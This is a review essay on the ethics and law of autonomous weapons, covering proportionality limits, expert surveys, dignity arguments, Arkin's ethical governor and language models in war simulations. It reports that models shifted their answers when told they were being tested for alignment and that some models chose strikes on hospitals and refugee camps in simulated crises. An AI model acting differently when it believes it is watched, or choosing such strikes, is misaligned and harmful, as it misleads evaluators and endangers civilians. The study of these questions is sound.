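Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a person could make the judgement instead of the machine, by deciding before launch how much civilian harm would be acceptable for each kind of target and programming the weapon with that limit. They suggest that accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If the fighting were so light that destroying a tank did not justify even one death, the commander would not use the weapon.

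Military advantage depends on context. An attack on a command post that kills five civilians achieves more early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray, and a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far behind the front. A fixed limit on civilian harm therefore has to be very conservative, unless the commander can change it by radio or the software can adjust it by rules that people have approved, for example by allowing more harm when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that nobody had yet developed such algorithms, and that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage by themselves any time soon.

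This is a good reply to the claim that a machine must be able to judge proportionality. A person can judge it, and the machine only has to count. If the limit is low, most of the machine's mistakes about military advantage will not harm civilians. But the limit protects civilians only if the weapon can detect them, and a small munition cannot count the people in a cellar. The military advantage may also fall sharply after launch. If the tank's crew has abandoned it, one civilian death may be excessive, and a weapon out of radio contact will keep applying the old limit.

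Limits set for each target also add up, so a weapon allowed one civilian death per tank could kill ten civilians on a mission where it finds ten tanks. Whether that is lawful may depend on whether the mission is one attack or ten, since the rule requires weighing the harm from a specific attack. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on the rule notes that lawyers have no common understanding of what "an attack" is. A careful commander would set a limit for the whole mission as well as for each target.

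American forces long used a number of this kind, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than this, it needed approval from higher up. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped the preset cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, defended such numbers as "critical" for making sure that commanders discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Her reason is consistent with *Losing Humanity*, because the cut-off made people deliberate. A commander still had to judge strikes that fell below it, whereas under Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal the weapon fires whenever the expected harm is below the limit.

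Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, takes a position between the two sides. He sees no need for human involvement in gathering information or in fast, instinctive decisions such as those in close combat, but wants people to decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict. Wagner similarly writes that a weapon lacking important information should abort or request human input. An army could combine these ideas with a preset limit, so that the weapon attacks when it predicts no civilian harm, refers the case to a person when it predicts some, and holds fire if it cannot reach anyone. Such a weapon would be of little use wherever the enemy jams its radio, and jamming is one of the main reasons for making weapons autonomous.

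### How far do experts agree?

Both sides compare machines with a reasonable commander, so it matters whether reasonable commanders agree. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published as *Unreliable Protection* in the European Journal of International Law in September 2020. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

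The researchers tested whether experts converged on similar answers, whether the answers responded to facts that ought to matter, and whether they resisted bias. The abstract of *Unreliable Protection* reports that the academics and officers, unlike the laypeople, did well on the second test and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement on the answers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said they lacked a "coefficient" by which to multiply military value to get the permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. His coefficient does the same job as V.

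The study also found large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Statman told the institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", which overstates the result, because the only other officers in the sample were American.

Differences in the numbers officers give can exaggerate how much they disagree about attacks. If one officer would accept at most 5 deaths and another at most 50, they disagree only about strikes that would kill between 6 and 50 people. Both would approve a strike that killed 2 and refuse one that killed 200. Officers answering a questionnaire also can't consult a lawyer or a superior. Still, many of the strikes that commanders argue over must fall within the range where such officers disagree.

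*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics about the targeted killing of terrorists, also found that judgements of proportionality responded to relevant facts. Experts therefore seem to know whether each fact makes an attack more or less proportionate, but not by how much.

The closest later work to a replication surveyed the general public. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler), published in June 2025, reports six studies from Israel and the United States. Most of the studies described a country that is defending itself and plans to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area (Petrova, 2026, *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*). Participants gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. People on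 the right consistently gave higher numbers than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional and participants imagined themselves as neutral observers. The gap persisted in a study the researchers ran as the Israel–Hamas war broke out in 2023.

In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their own political side either accepted or opposed such deaths. The data changed what participants believed about their side but not the number they gave. The questions were about morality and the participants were not soldiers, so the results do not show how officers apply the law. They do suggest that people's answers come partly from personal values, which more legal training might not change much.

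Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises an argument by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen about another weakness in human judgement: people become numb as deaths mount, so a life that seems precious by itself counts for less among many. A formula could count the hundredth death the same as the first, but a machine trained on human decisions would probably learn the numbness too.

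### Whose number should a machine use?

Disagreement among experts both weakens and supports the impossibility claim. It weakens the claim because, if reasonable commanders give widely different answers, a machine whose answers fall within their range cannot be failing a standard that they meet. Human Rights Watch's argument depends on human judgement capturing something a machine would miss, but the experiment gives little sign that the experts shared an answer.

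The specification claim, however, is stronger. Engineers have no agreed V to program, and training on examples, which helps with uniforms, does not help here because the experts who would label the examples disagree about the labels. Engineers would have to take a side, for example by choosing the American officers' answers over the Israeli ones. Their choice would also matter more than any one officer's view, because the same number would govern every attack by every copy of the weapon. But lawyers and parliaments could examine and dispute a written number before a war, which they cannot do with a colonel's intuition.

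*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) shows how easily a computer can produce a proportionality score once somebody has chosen the weights. It simulates an officer and an AI system planning a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. The score stays slightly positive for the first thirty minutes. Then trust between officer and machine collapses, the machine loses authority, and the military advantage turns negative, because Maathuis and Cools made the advantage depend partly on how much authority the machine has. The air defences have not changed, so the fall in the score comes from the modellers' assumptions and is not a finding about the attack.

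Language models can supply weights of their own, but these may not be stable. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war, while varying five facts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models. When Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models. Civilian victims moved up mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilians.

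The decision to start a war falls under different rules from a single strike, and Chupilkin described casualties only as "low" or "high", so nobody can derive a V from the results. But a sentence that changed no fact about the war shifted the balance between success and civilian lives. An army that took its V from such a model would need to know which wording had produced it. The model's answers would also be hard to test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) can count strikes on civilian targets because everyone agrees that those are wrong, but a benchmark for proportionality needs somebody to choose the limit first.

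Cohen, who also works at the Israel Democracy Institute, concluded from the experiment that since experts cannot agree on a number, the law should concentrate on how an army reaches its decision and how it investigates afterwards. *Unreliable Protection* also led to a philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, which questions whether experts can give practical guidance and proposes approaching the rule through virtue ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with good character. Both suggestions focus on the people who choose the number. They fit Sharkey's demand for accountable commanders better than they fit a preset limit, though a commander can also set a limit carefully and answer for it later.

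The experiment suggests that an army could ask several hundred officers and lawyers for their limits, then program a weapon with a limit low enough for nearly all of them to accept. Hardly any expert would then call the weapon's attacks excessive, but the army would forgo many attacks that most commanders would approve. The experts would also be answering about a headquarters whose importance the questionnaire had described. In the field, somebody or something would still have to find out whether the headquarters was directing an offensive that day or had moved out the night before.

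## Does killing in war require a moral judgement that machines cannot make?

Some critics would oppose an autonomous weapon even if it recognised every fighter and every surrender, and never caused more civilian harm than experienced officers would accept. They think a decision to kill requires moral judgement, and that a machine's output is not a judgement even when it matches what a good officer would have decided.

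In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) tried to find a sounder basis for this view. They found most earlier objections to autonomous weapons unsatisfactory, either because better technology might remove the fault or because the same objection would count against driverless cars. They argued instead that nobody can write morality down as rules and, separately, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

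### Can anyone write morality down?

A blog post about the paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), lays out the argument about rules in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which means that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

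The case against the weapons also depends on a premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war. The premise is that those who fight should be moral agents, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

Purves and colleagues mostly defend the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified. They rely on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code", applying it mechanically would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong. For example, the rule "Spare anyone who drops their rifle" sounds right until a man drops his rifle to throw a grenade. The rule could include an exception for grenades, but a frightened conscript may be throwing his grenade away. Even philosophers who believe in general principles, including utilitarians and followers of Kant, mostly accept that applying them takes judgement.

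The claim that a machine would need such a code is weaker and received much less defence. Engineers can train a machine on examples without writing down any principles, as they do to make it recognise uniforms. Philosophical Disquisitions raises this objection and adds that a computer might one day emulate a human brain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot should also interpret and respond to human blame, which would let people keep correcting it in service.

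McDowell was writing about rules that a person could state and apply, and machines don't need a code in that sense. His argument doesn't rule out that some computation, however long and unreadable, could reproduce a good person's verdicts. One could call a trained network a code, since it consists of numbers and instructions for combining them, but then "codifiable" means only that some program gives the right answers. Nobody has shown, by the halting problem or otherwise, that morality is uncodifiable in this sense. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also holds that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents, which raises the same question about what counts as a code.

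Purves and colleagues had in mind weapons with narrow skills, which could not diagnose an illness or pass for a person in conversation. Language models now do both, and they discuss moral dilemmas that no programmer foresaw. These abilities don't make them good judges. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence about testing changed how the models weighed success against civilian lives.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes an objection that is harder to answer with training. He calls ethics "a realm of meanings". Intentional killing is murder unless, for example, it happens in self-defence or between combatants in a declared war, and telling these cases apart requires concepts such as intention, rights and justice. Even a machine that sorted killings correctly might not understand why murder is evil. Sparrow may be right that such a machine would not be ethical, but civilians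 it correctly spared would have little reason to object to that.

He also doubts that a weapon could refer hard moral cases to a person, because recognising a case as hard takes the same judgement as deciding it. This argument is persuasive if the weapon has to notice a moral difficulty, but less so if the weapon calls a person whenever it detects a possible civilian, which requires good sensors but not moral judgement.

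Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example of how insisting on moral judgement might lead to more mistakes. A soldier with sound judgement is slow and misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgement picks the wrong one 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, preferring the soldier would mean fifteen more on the wrong target. Purves and colleagues concede that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, but they answer that a correct choice is not enough if nobody made it for the right reasons.

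### Does it matter why a soldier kills?

Their argument about reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, and this counts against using one.

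To support the first step, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the hurt an act would cause as a reason not to do it. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and always obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

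Purves and colleagues accept that the argument therefore condemns, at least to some degree, a soldier who obeys the law from bad motives. They reply that armies can't avoid recruiting a few sociopaths but don't have to adopt a policy of deploying large numbers of them. In their view, fielding autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy.

The law of war is less demanding. A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant out of hatred commits no war crime if the target and the method are lawful. Just war theory does require a right intention, but mainly for the decision to go to war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to each act of killing, citing Augustine, Aquinas and the modern philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) objects that the traditional theory does not include this extension. He adds that driverless cars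 also face life-and-death choices, in accidents where they cannot spare everyone, so the argument does not apply only to weapons.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses the same concern to argue for the machines. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but might not, whereas a machine that has no reasons cannot act for the wrong ones. The article concludes that if motives are all that matters, we should prefer the machine to any soldier who falls short of the ideal.

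Purves and Jenkins, two of the original three philosophers, had already conceded part of this. With Skerker, they write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, we might have to welcome their replacement by machines. The argument therefore depends on how many soldiers kill from such motives, although Purves and colleagues had wanted one that did not depend on facts that might change.

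### The dignity argument

The dignity argument is about what we owe to the person who dies. In 2012 Peter Asaro, a co-founder of ICRAC, derived it from the human rights to life and due process. He argued that these rights create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that it is legitimate in that individual case. Heyns's 2013 report made the related argument that a person should have to make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each death, and that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not hold that power.

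In its papers and speeches to the CCW, the Holy See argues from the nature of persons. It holds that a decision over life and death requires moral reasoning, a human capacity that no program can replace. Tomasi therefore told delegates in 2014 that technical compliance with the law would not be sufficient. Pope Francis reached the same conclusion at the G7 summit in June 2024, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. A government need not be Catholic to agree, but it has to accept that it matters whether a human or a machine makes the decision, even if the same people die.

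According to Gubrud, ICRAC's founding mission statement only proposed discussing whether to forbid machines to decide to kill. Its Berlin Statement went further and declared, without claiming to prove it, that it is unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. Gubrud called this the "Principle of Human Control". The statement added that at least one human must be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision.

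Gubrud thought a declaration was necessary because existing law would not produce a ban. If the main worry were that the weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, the remedy would be to regulate them until the technology was good enough. Gubrud's principles forbid machines to decide to use violence, even against other machines. But Gubrud exempts guns that defend inhabited places against incoming weapons, where following the principle would get people killed.

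Another version of the argument is about the people who use the weapons. *Crimes of Dispassion* draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher of the atomic age, who feared that people could be used "like screws in a machine" for acts whose effects they could not imagine. This version does not require a theory of what machines understand, but it seems to apply equally to a bomber crew, so it cannot by itself show that autonomy is the problem.

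### Does the robot do the killing?

Sparrow develops the dignity argument in most detail. In *Robots and respect*, he thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. But he accepts that autonomous targeting might be defensible against submarines, aircraft, tanks or artillery in a defined area, where military targets are distinctive and civilians are few, and that a machine might even do better than people there. He therefore rejects the claim that such weapons are "inherently indiscriminate". If they are still wrong in these settings, the reason must be something other than civilian deaths.

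Sparrow draws on Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. An attack must be aimed at them as a subject, in response to something about them, such as that they are fighting. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a robot chooses the target, because in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

But this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer and can have the right attitude towards the enemy without knowing who will die. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know either, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. Sparrow admits that at least some planned weapons probably have no agency and are better understood as tools. He also points out that defenders of the weapons weaken their case when they praise a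 machine's complex decisions and then call it a mere tool.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) similarly argues that the critics Sparrow and Purves and colleagues are incoherent, because they describe a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. The tool view seems right for the V2U, the Russian munition that searches for its own targets. It understands what it is doing no more than a mine does, and the people who chose its target categories and launched it are the ones who kill.

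Sparrow has a fallback argument that applies even if robots are only tools. He argues that what counts as respect depends partly on shared custom. Mutilating a dead soldier, for example, causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and interprets this hostility as a belief that sending one treats people "like vermin". The robot may fire the same missile a helicopter would have fired, but he argues that the officer launched a robot, so the robot is the means of killing.

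In the similarly titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves replied that the moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory. With Skerker, they later noted that poison gas, starvation and napalm are cruel to their victims, while a robot need not be. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), says it is hard to call a weapon evil in itself because it cannot tell civilians from fighters. Even anti-personnel mines can defend a marked site that is fenced to keep civilians out. His case therefore rests on respect, and so partly on public attitudes. If people came to regard robots as ordinary military equipment, sending one might no longer express contempt.

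Skerker and colleagues propose a basis less dependent on opinion, the "martial contract". Under it, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine has no personal projects and no sense of its own mortality, so it cannot understand this value. It therefore cannot hold the permission to attack, and a commander cannot transfer that permission to it. This would explain how a robot could wrong even a lawful target. However, the argument fits volunteers best, and Skerker and colleagues leave aside the harder case of conscripts. The question about tools also applies here, because a commander who uses a robot as a tool has not transferred any permission to it.

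### What a moral claim gains and loses

As Skerker and colleagues define it, a principled objection of this kind counts against the weapons even if they would win a just war with the fewest possible casualties. Campaigners who rely on it therefore don't have to predict what machines will be able to do in 2040. This may help explain why the campaign later put more weight on dignity.

This claim gives a government that rejects its premise no evidence to check. Critics who say that drones confuse hoes with rifles can show a sceptical delegate the footage, but those who say that death by algorithm is an indignity can only appeal to a conviction that the delegate may not share. Under the CCW's consensus rule, one unconvinced government can block a ban. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that which side bears the burden depends on the class of argument, and that advocates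 of a ban have not yet met theirs.

Some moral claims also depend partly on what the technology can do. Purves and colleagues say that their reason against the weapons always applies but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so they do not call for an absolute prohibition. Their example is a landmine that could recognise civilians and spare them. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons, yet they accept that sparing civilians would make it a moral improvement in that respect. Weighing the objection against lives saved requires knowing how many lives the machine would save.

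Sparrow resists this kind of weighing. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three, so he thinks the standard for protecting civilians is perfection. He also denies that civilians consent to robots by saying they prefer them to badly trained soldiers, since the attacker has given them only those two choices. Both points are fair to the civilians, but neither helps a commander decide what to do when every available option will sometimes kill the wrong person. Heyns's suggestion that machine killing may be inherently wrong avoids weighing altogether. Governments would have to give up the weapons even if more civilians died as a result, which would be hard to justify to a government that doubts the premise.

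### Does the law require a person to judge?

A state could not dismiss the moral premise so easily if the law already contained it. Asaro thinks it does, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. The wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives him some support. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 its drafters can only have meant people. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) takes nearly the opposite view and defends delegating even the making and enforcement of law to machines. In another paper, MacIntosh discusses the objection that human judgement should enter at every point, especially just before a weapon kills somebody.

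Gubrud wanted a ban but doubted that the law settles the matter. A commander who knows a weapon's limits might lawfully accept the risk that it will misjudge a situation, as commanders already do with human troops. Gubrud also thought a machine could use a database of past cases to assess whether harm is excessive, and that people could review its decisions afterwards.

The law requires more than a lawful result, because attackers must verify the target and weigh the expected harm before they attack. But the Protocol does not say that a human must do this separately for each person killed, or at the last moment. A commander who studies a weapon and confines it to a stretch of sea without civilian ships has made a judgement about the attack. Asaro's requirement of a human decision in each case goes further than the Protocol.

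Critics who want more can turn to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the Protocol's version, civilians and combatants remain protected in cases that treaties do not cover by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause suits the dignity argument because it protects combatants too, including those an enemy may kill under the rule on distinction. Its reference to public conscience also resembles Sparrow's appeal to shared attitudes.

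A defender of the weapons can reply that the targeting rules already cover every attack, whatever the weapon, and leave no gap for the clause to fill. It is also unclear how to measure public conscience. People who tell pollsters they oppose killer robots may not be thinking of a gun that shoots down missiles. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) treats the repugnance of autonomous weapons and their legal prohibition as separate questions, which seems right, since much lawful killing is repugnant. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate a ban, but it is weak evidence that the law already contains one.

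### When a person decides but the machine has chosen the facts

Requiring a person to approve every strike might not satisfy the moral claim either. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents, which can plan a task, direct sensors and remember earlier results. Armies want such agents for data fusion, or combining reports from many sources into one picture. Davidovic argues that this use is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that the GGE's draft calls for.

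In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent might notice that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. It can also decide which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports, and whether it is confident enough to answer without asking anyone. The commander then decides what to do about the truck the agent has picked out.

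Davidovic compares this commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain why a particular target was hit, and that giving final approval is not enough.

Commanders have always relied on staff to choose what to show them, but a staff officer exercises judgement and can answer for leaving something out. If an AI agent omits the decisive report, there may be no one who judged it unimportant. There is limited evidence that armies already use AI agents this way. Davidovic found no public sign that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, runs on a language model. However, a US strategy of January 2026 calls for developing AI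 agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic lists four purposes behind demands for human judgement: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. A ban on these agents seems unrealistic to Davidovic, who recommends better testing, stronger oversight and some fixed limits that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. These measures could make the weapons safer, but they would not satisfy someone who holds the dignity argument, because testing a weapon does not mean that a person has considered whether the target should die.

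## Do machines follow the law of war better or worse than people?

If machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, that could outweigh even the moral objection of Purves and colleagues. Ronald Arkin, who debated Sharkey in Geneva in 2014, thinks machines might one day do so. Finding out whether he is right requires measuring how often both machines and people make mistakes.

### The ethical governor, step by step

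Arkin wanted to fit armed robots with a brake. He called it the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In 2009 he and two colleagues at Georgia Tech described a prototype that ran in simulation. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In the tests, the rest of the robot proposed to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. It works like this:

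1. The robot's perception software assigns each thing it detects to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a number for how certain it is. People set the minimum certainty before the mission.
2. The governor turns this information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Those taken from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Others apply only to the current mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
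4. If none applies, it looks for an order that requires the attack, such as one to engage enemy convoys. Without such an order, the robot does not fire.
5. It then searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. If even that harm is too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule applied, and the robot resumes its mission.

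Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

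The governor used a table to judge whether that was acceptable. The table matched five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage. At the lowest level of necessity it allowed no collateral damage, and at the highest it allowed even "high" damage. The team called these entries purely hypothetical. For a real war, somebody would have to fill in the table, so the governor applies a person's choice of the missing value V, the worth of a target in civilian lives, rather than supplying its own. The preset limits that Schmitt and Thurnher suggested would work in much the same way.

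The simulations show that the program applies its rules consistently to the facts it receives, but not that a robot would get those facts right, because in both tests the drone had already identified its target correctly. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate identification would become possible.

The governor also handles missing information inconsistently. If the robot's certainty about the target falls below the minimum, it holds fire. But if its sensors miss the hospital next door, the statement "the target is near a medical facility" never appears, so no prohibition applies and the attack can go ahead. A database of protected buildings would help with hospitals, but not with a family sheltering in a barn.

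### Could a robot outdo a soldier?

Arkin gave his reasons for optimism in a talk at the ICRC's expert meeting of March 2014, summarised in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is uncertain. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Engineers can leave out fear and anger. A robot also need not have the tendency of people under stress to notice only what fits their expectations, known as "scenario fulfilment". A robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

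Most of Arkin's evidence is about people. He cites military writing on the causes of war crimes and a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating noncombatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. This supports his view that soldiers often fall short of the law of war, but it doesn't show that robots would do better. The survey also measures misconduct, while many civilian deaths in war come from honest mistakes. Using machines that don't feel anger would prevent some crimes, but the lack of anger wouldn't help a machine tell a farmer from a fighter.

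A robot without anger would not restrain an angry commander. One counterargument Arkin lists is that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. If they are, a robot would carry out an unlawful order that some soldiers would have refused.

Arkin called his laboratory's work "baby-steps" and said that robots could never be perfectly ethical. He expected them to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he named included recognising targets on the spot and recognising people who are hors de combat. Human Rights Watch thought that robots would fail even with safeguards because they lack human qualities. Arkin replied, in effect, that a robot could make fewer illegal attacks than a person without having all of a person's moral faculties.

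He also required that the robot obey the law better than soldiers do without performing its mission worse, a condition that people who repeat his argument often leave out. A robot that never fires has a perfect legal record, so a fair comparison has to count the fighters it misses as well as the civilians it hits. Noto La Diega (2018) objects in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that holding fire whenever in doubt would make such weapons much less useful.

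Sharkey (2012) had already objected that the governor relies on information from other systems that nobody had built. At the ICRC meeting, Sharkey said that after decades of research, automatic target recognition worked only against military objects in uncluttered places, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea. He expected better sensors in the longer term, but said that methods for determining whether a target is legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet". He added that a person's failure at a task doesn't show that a machine would do it better, since people may be poorly suited to the task.

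Sharkey gave no error rates either. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He listed perceiving patterns and deliberative reasoning among the things humans do better than computers, and software has improved greatly at both since 2014. But his objection to the governor doesn't depend on that list. Darren Ansell, another speaker at the meeting, explained that perception is hard to get right because a machine builds its beliefs on other uncertain beliefs. If an attack depends on three independent judgements and the machine is right about each 90% of the time, it will be right about all three only 73% of the time.

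In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin cites this as an example of scenario fulfilment. Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, puts much of the blame on the ship's software, which had given the airliner a label that had shortly before belonged to a fighter jet coming in to land. Fleischman's paper is carelessly edited and gives the flight two different numbers, but his explanation is compatible with Arkin's, since a misleading label does most harm when the crew expects an attack. We therefore can't count the shootdown as a purely human or purely mechanical error.

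Other writers drew firmer conclusions without better data. Fleischman called the governor's goal impossible, arguing that correct moral reasoning would need a complete description of the situation. Soldiers would fail that standard too. At the other extreme, Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argued that autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war if they were sophisticated enough. Their argument doesn't establish whether any weapon ever will be.

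### What the United States and Russia offered as evidence

The fullest government version of Arkin's claim is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It describes five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed.
- Software can search hours of drone video and alert commanders to civilians they would have missed.
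- Better models can predict the effects of a strike more accurately.
- Weapons that find and track targets automatically can hit them more precisely, with smaller warheads.
- Robots can scout ahead of soldiers, who then have less need to shoot back in a hurry.

The examples are real, and some are impressive. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper also describes a missile under development that would deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its target. Many of the footnotes cite manufacturers' own pages, and none of the examples includes a misidentification rate or a count of civilians harmed.

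Most of this evidence is about how accurately weapons hit targets that people have chosen. A laser-guided bomb goes where somebody points the laser, so if that person points it at a wedding, a more accurate bomb will hit the wedding more reliably. Precision saves civilians near a correctly chosen target, which is a large benefit, but Sharkey and Human Rights Watch doubted whether a machine could choose the target. Two of the five benefits come from software that advises people, so an army could have them without fielding any autonomous weapon.

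The closest example to the disputed case is the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which scatters submunitions that detect and attack armoured vehicles. It is probably safer for civilians than older cluster bombs, whose submunitions are unguided, but that does not establish that it is safer than a soldier who can look before shooting.

The United States did not adopt Arkin's design. Its *Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (August 2018) stated that nobody has to program a machine to make legal assessments, such as whether a target is a military objective. People can use even simple automation lawfully, for example by confining it to a set area. This position avoids most of Sharkey's objections because it leaves the legal judgement with the commander, but it also gives up Arkin's main promise, a machine that detects when an attack has become illegal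 and does not carry it out. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeated the humanitarian argument and referred delegates to the 2018 paper.

Russia, which saw no convincing case for new restrictions, claimed at the preparatory meeting of September 2026 that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" under the law of war. It offered even less evidence for this claim, and the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, contains no example or figure in support. In 2017, Noto La Diega reports, Russia had opposed a preventive ban partly because of "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems". By 2026 it had at least one probable sample, the V2U, but it presented no data to the meeting showing that the V2U spares civilians better than a piloted drone would.

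### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have recently begun to measure how well language models follow the law of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tested three models in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for fourteen turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of thirty, fifteen of which were strikes. Five of these strike options had plainly civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

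| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two in three | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 |

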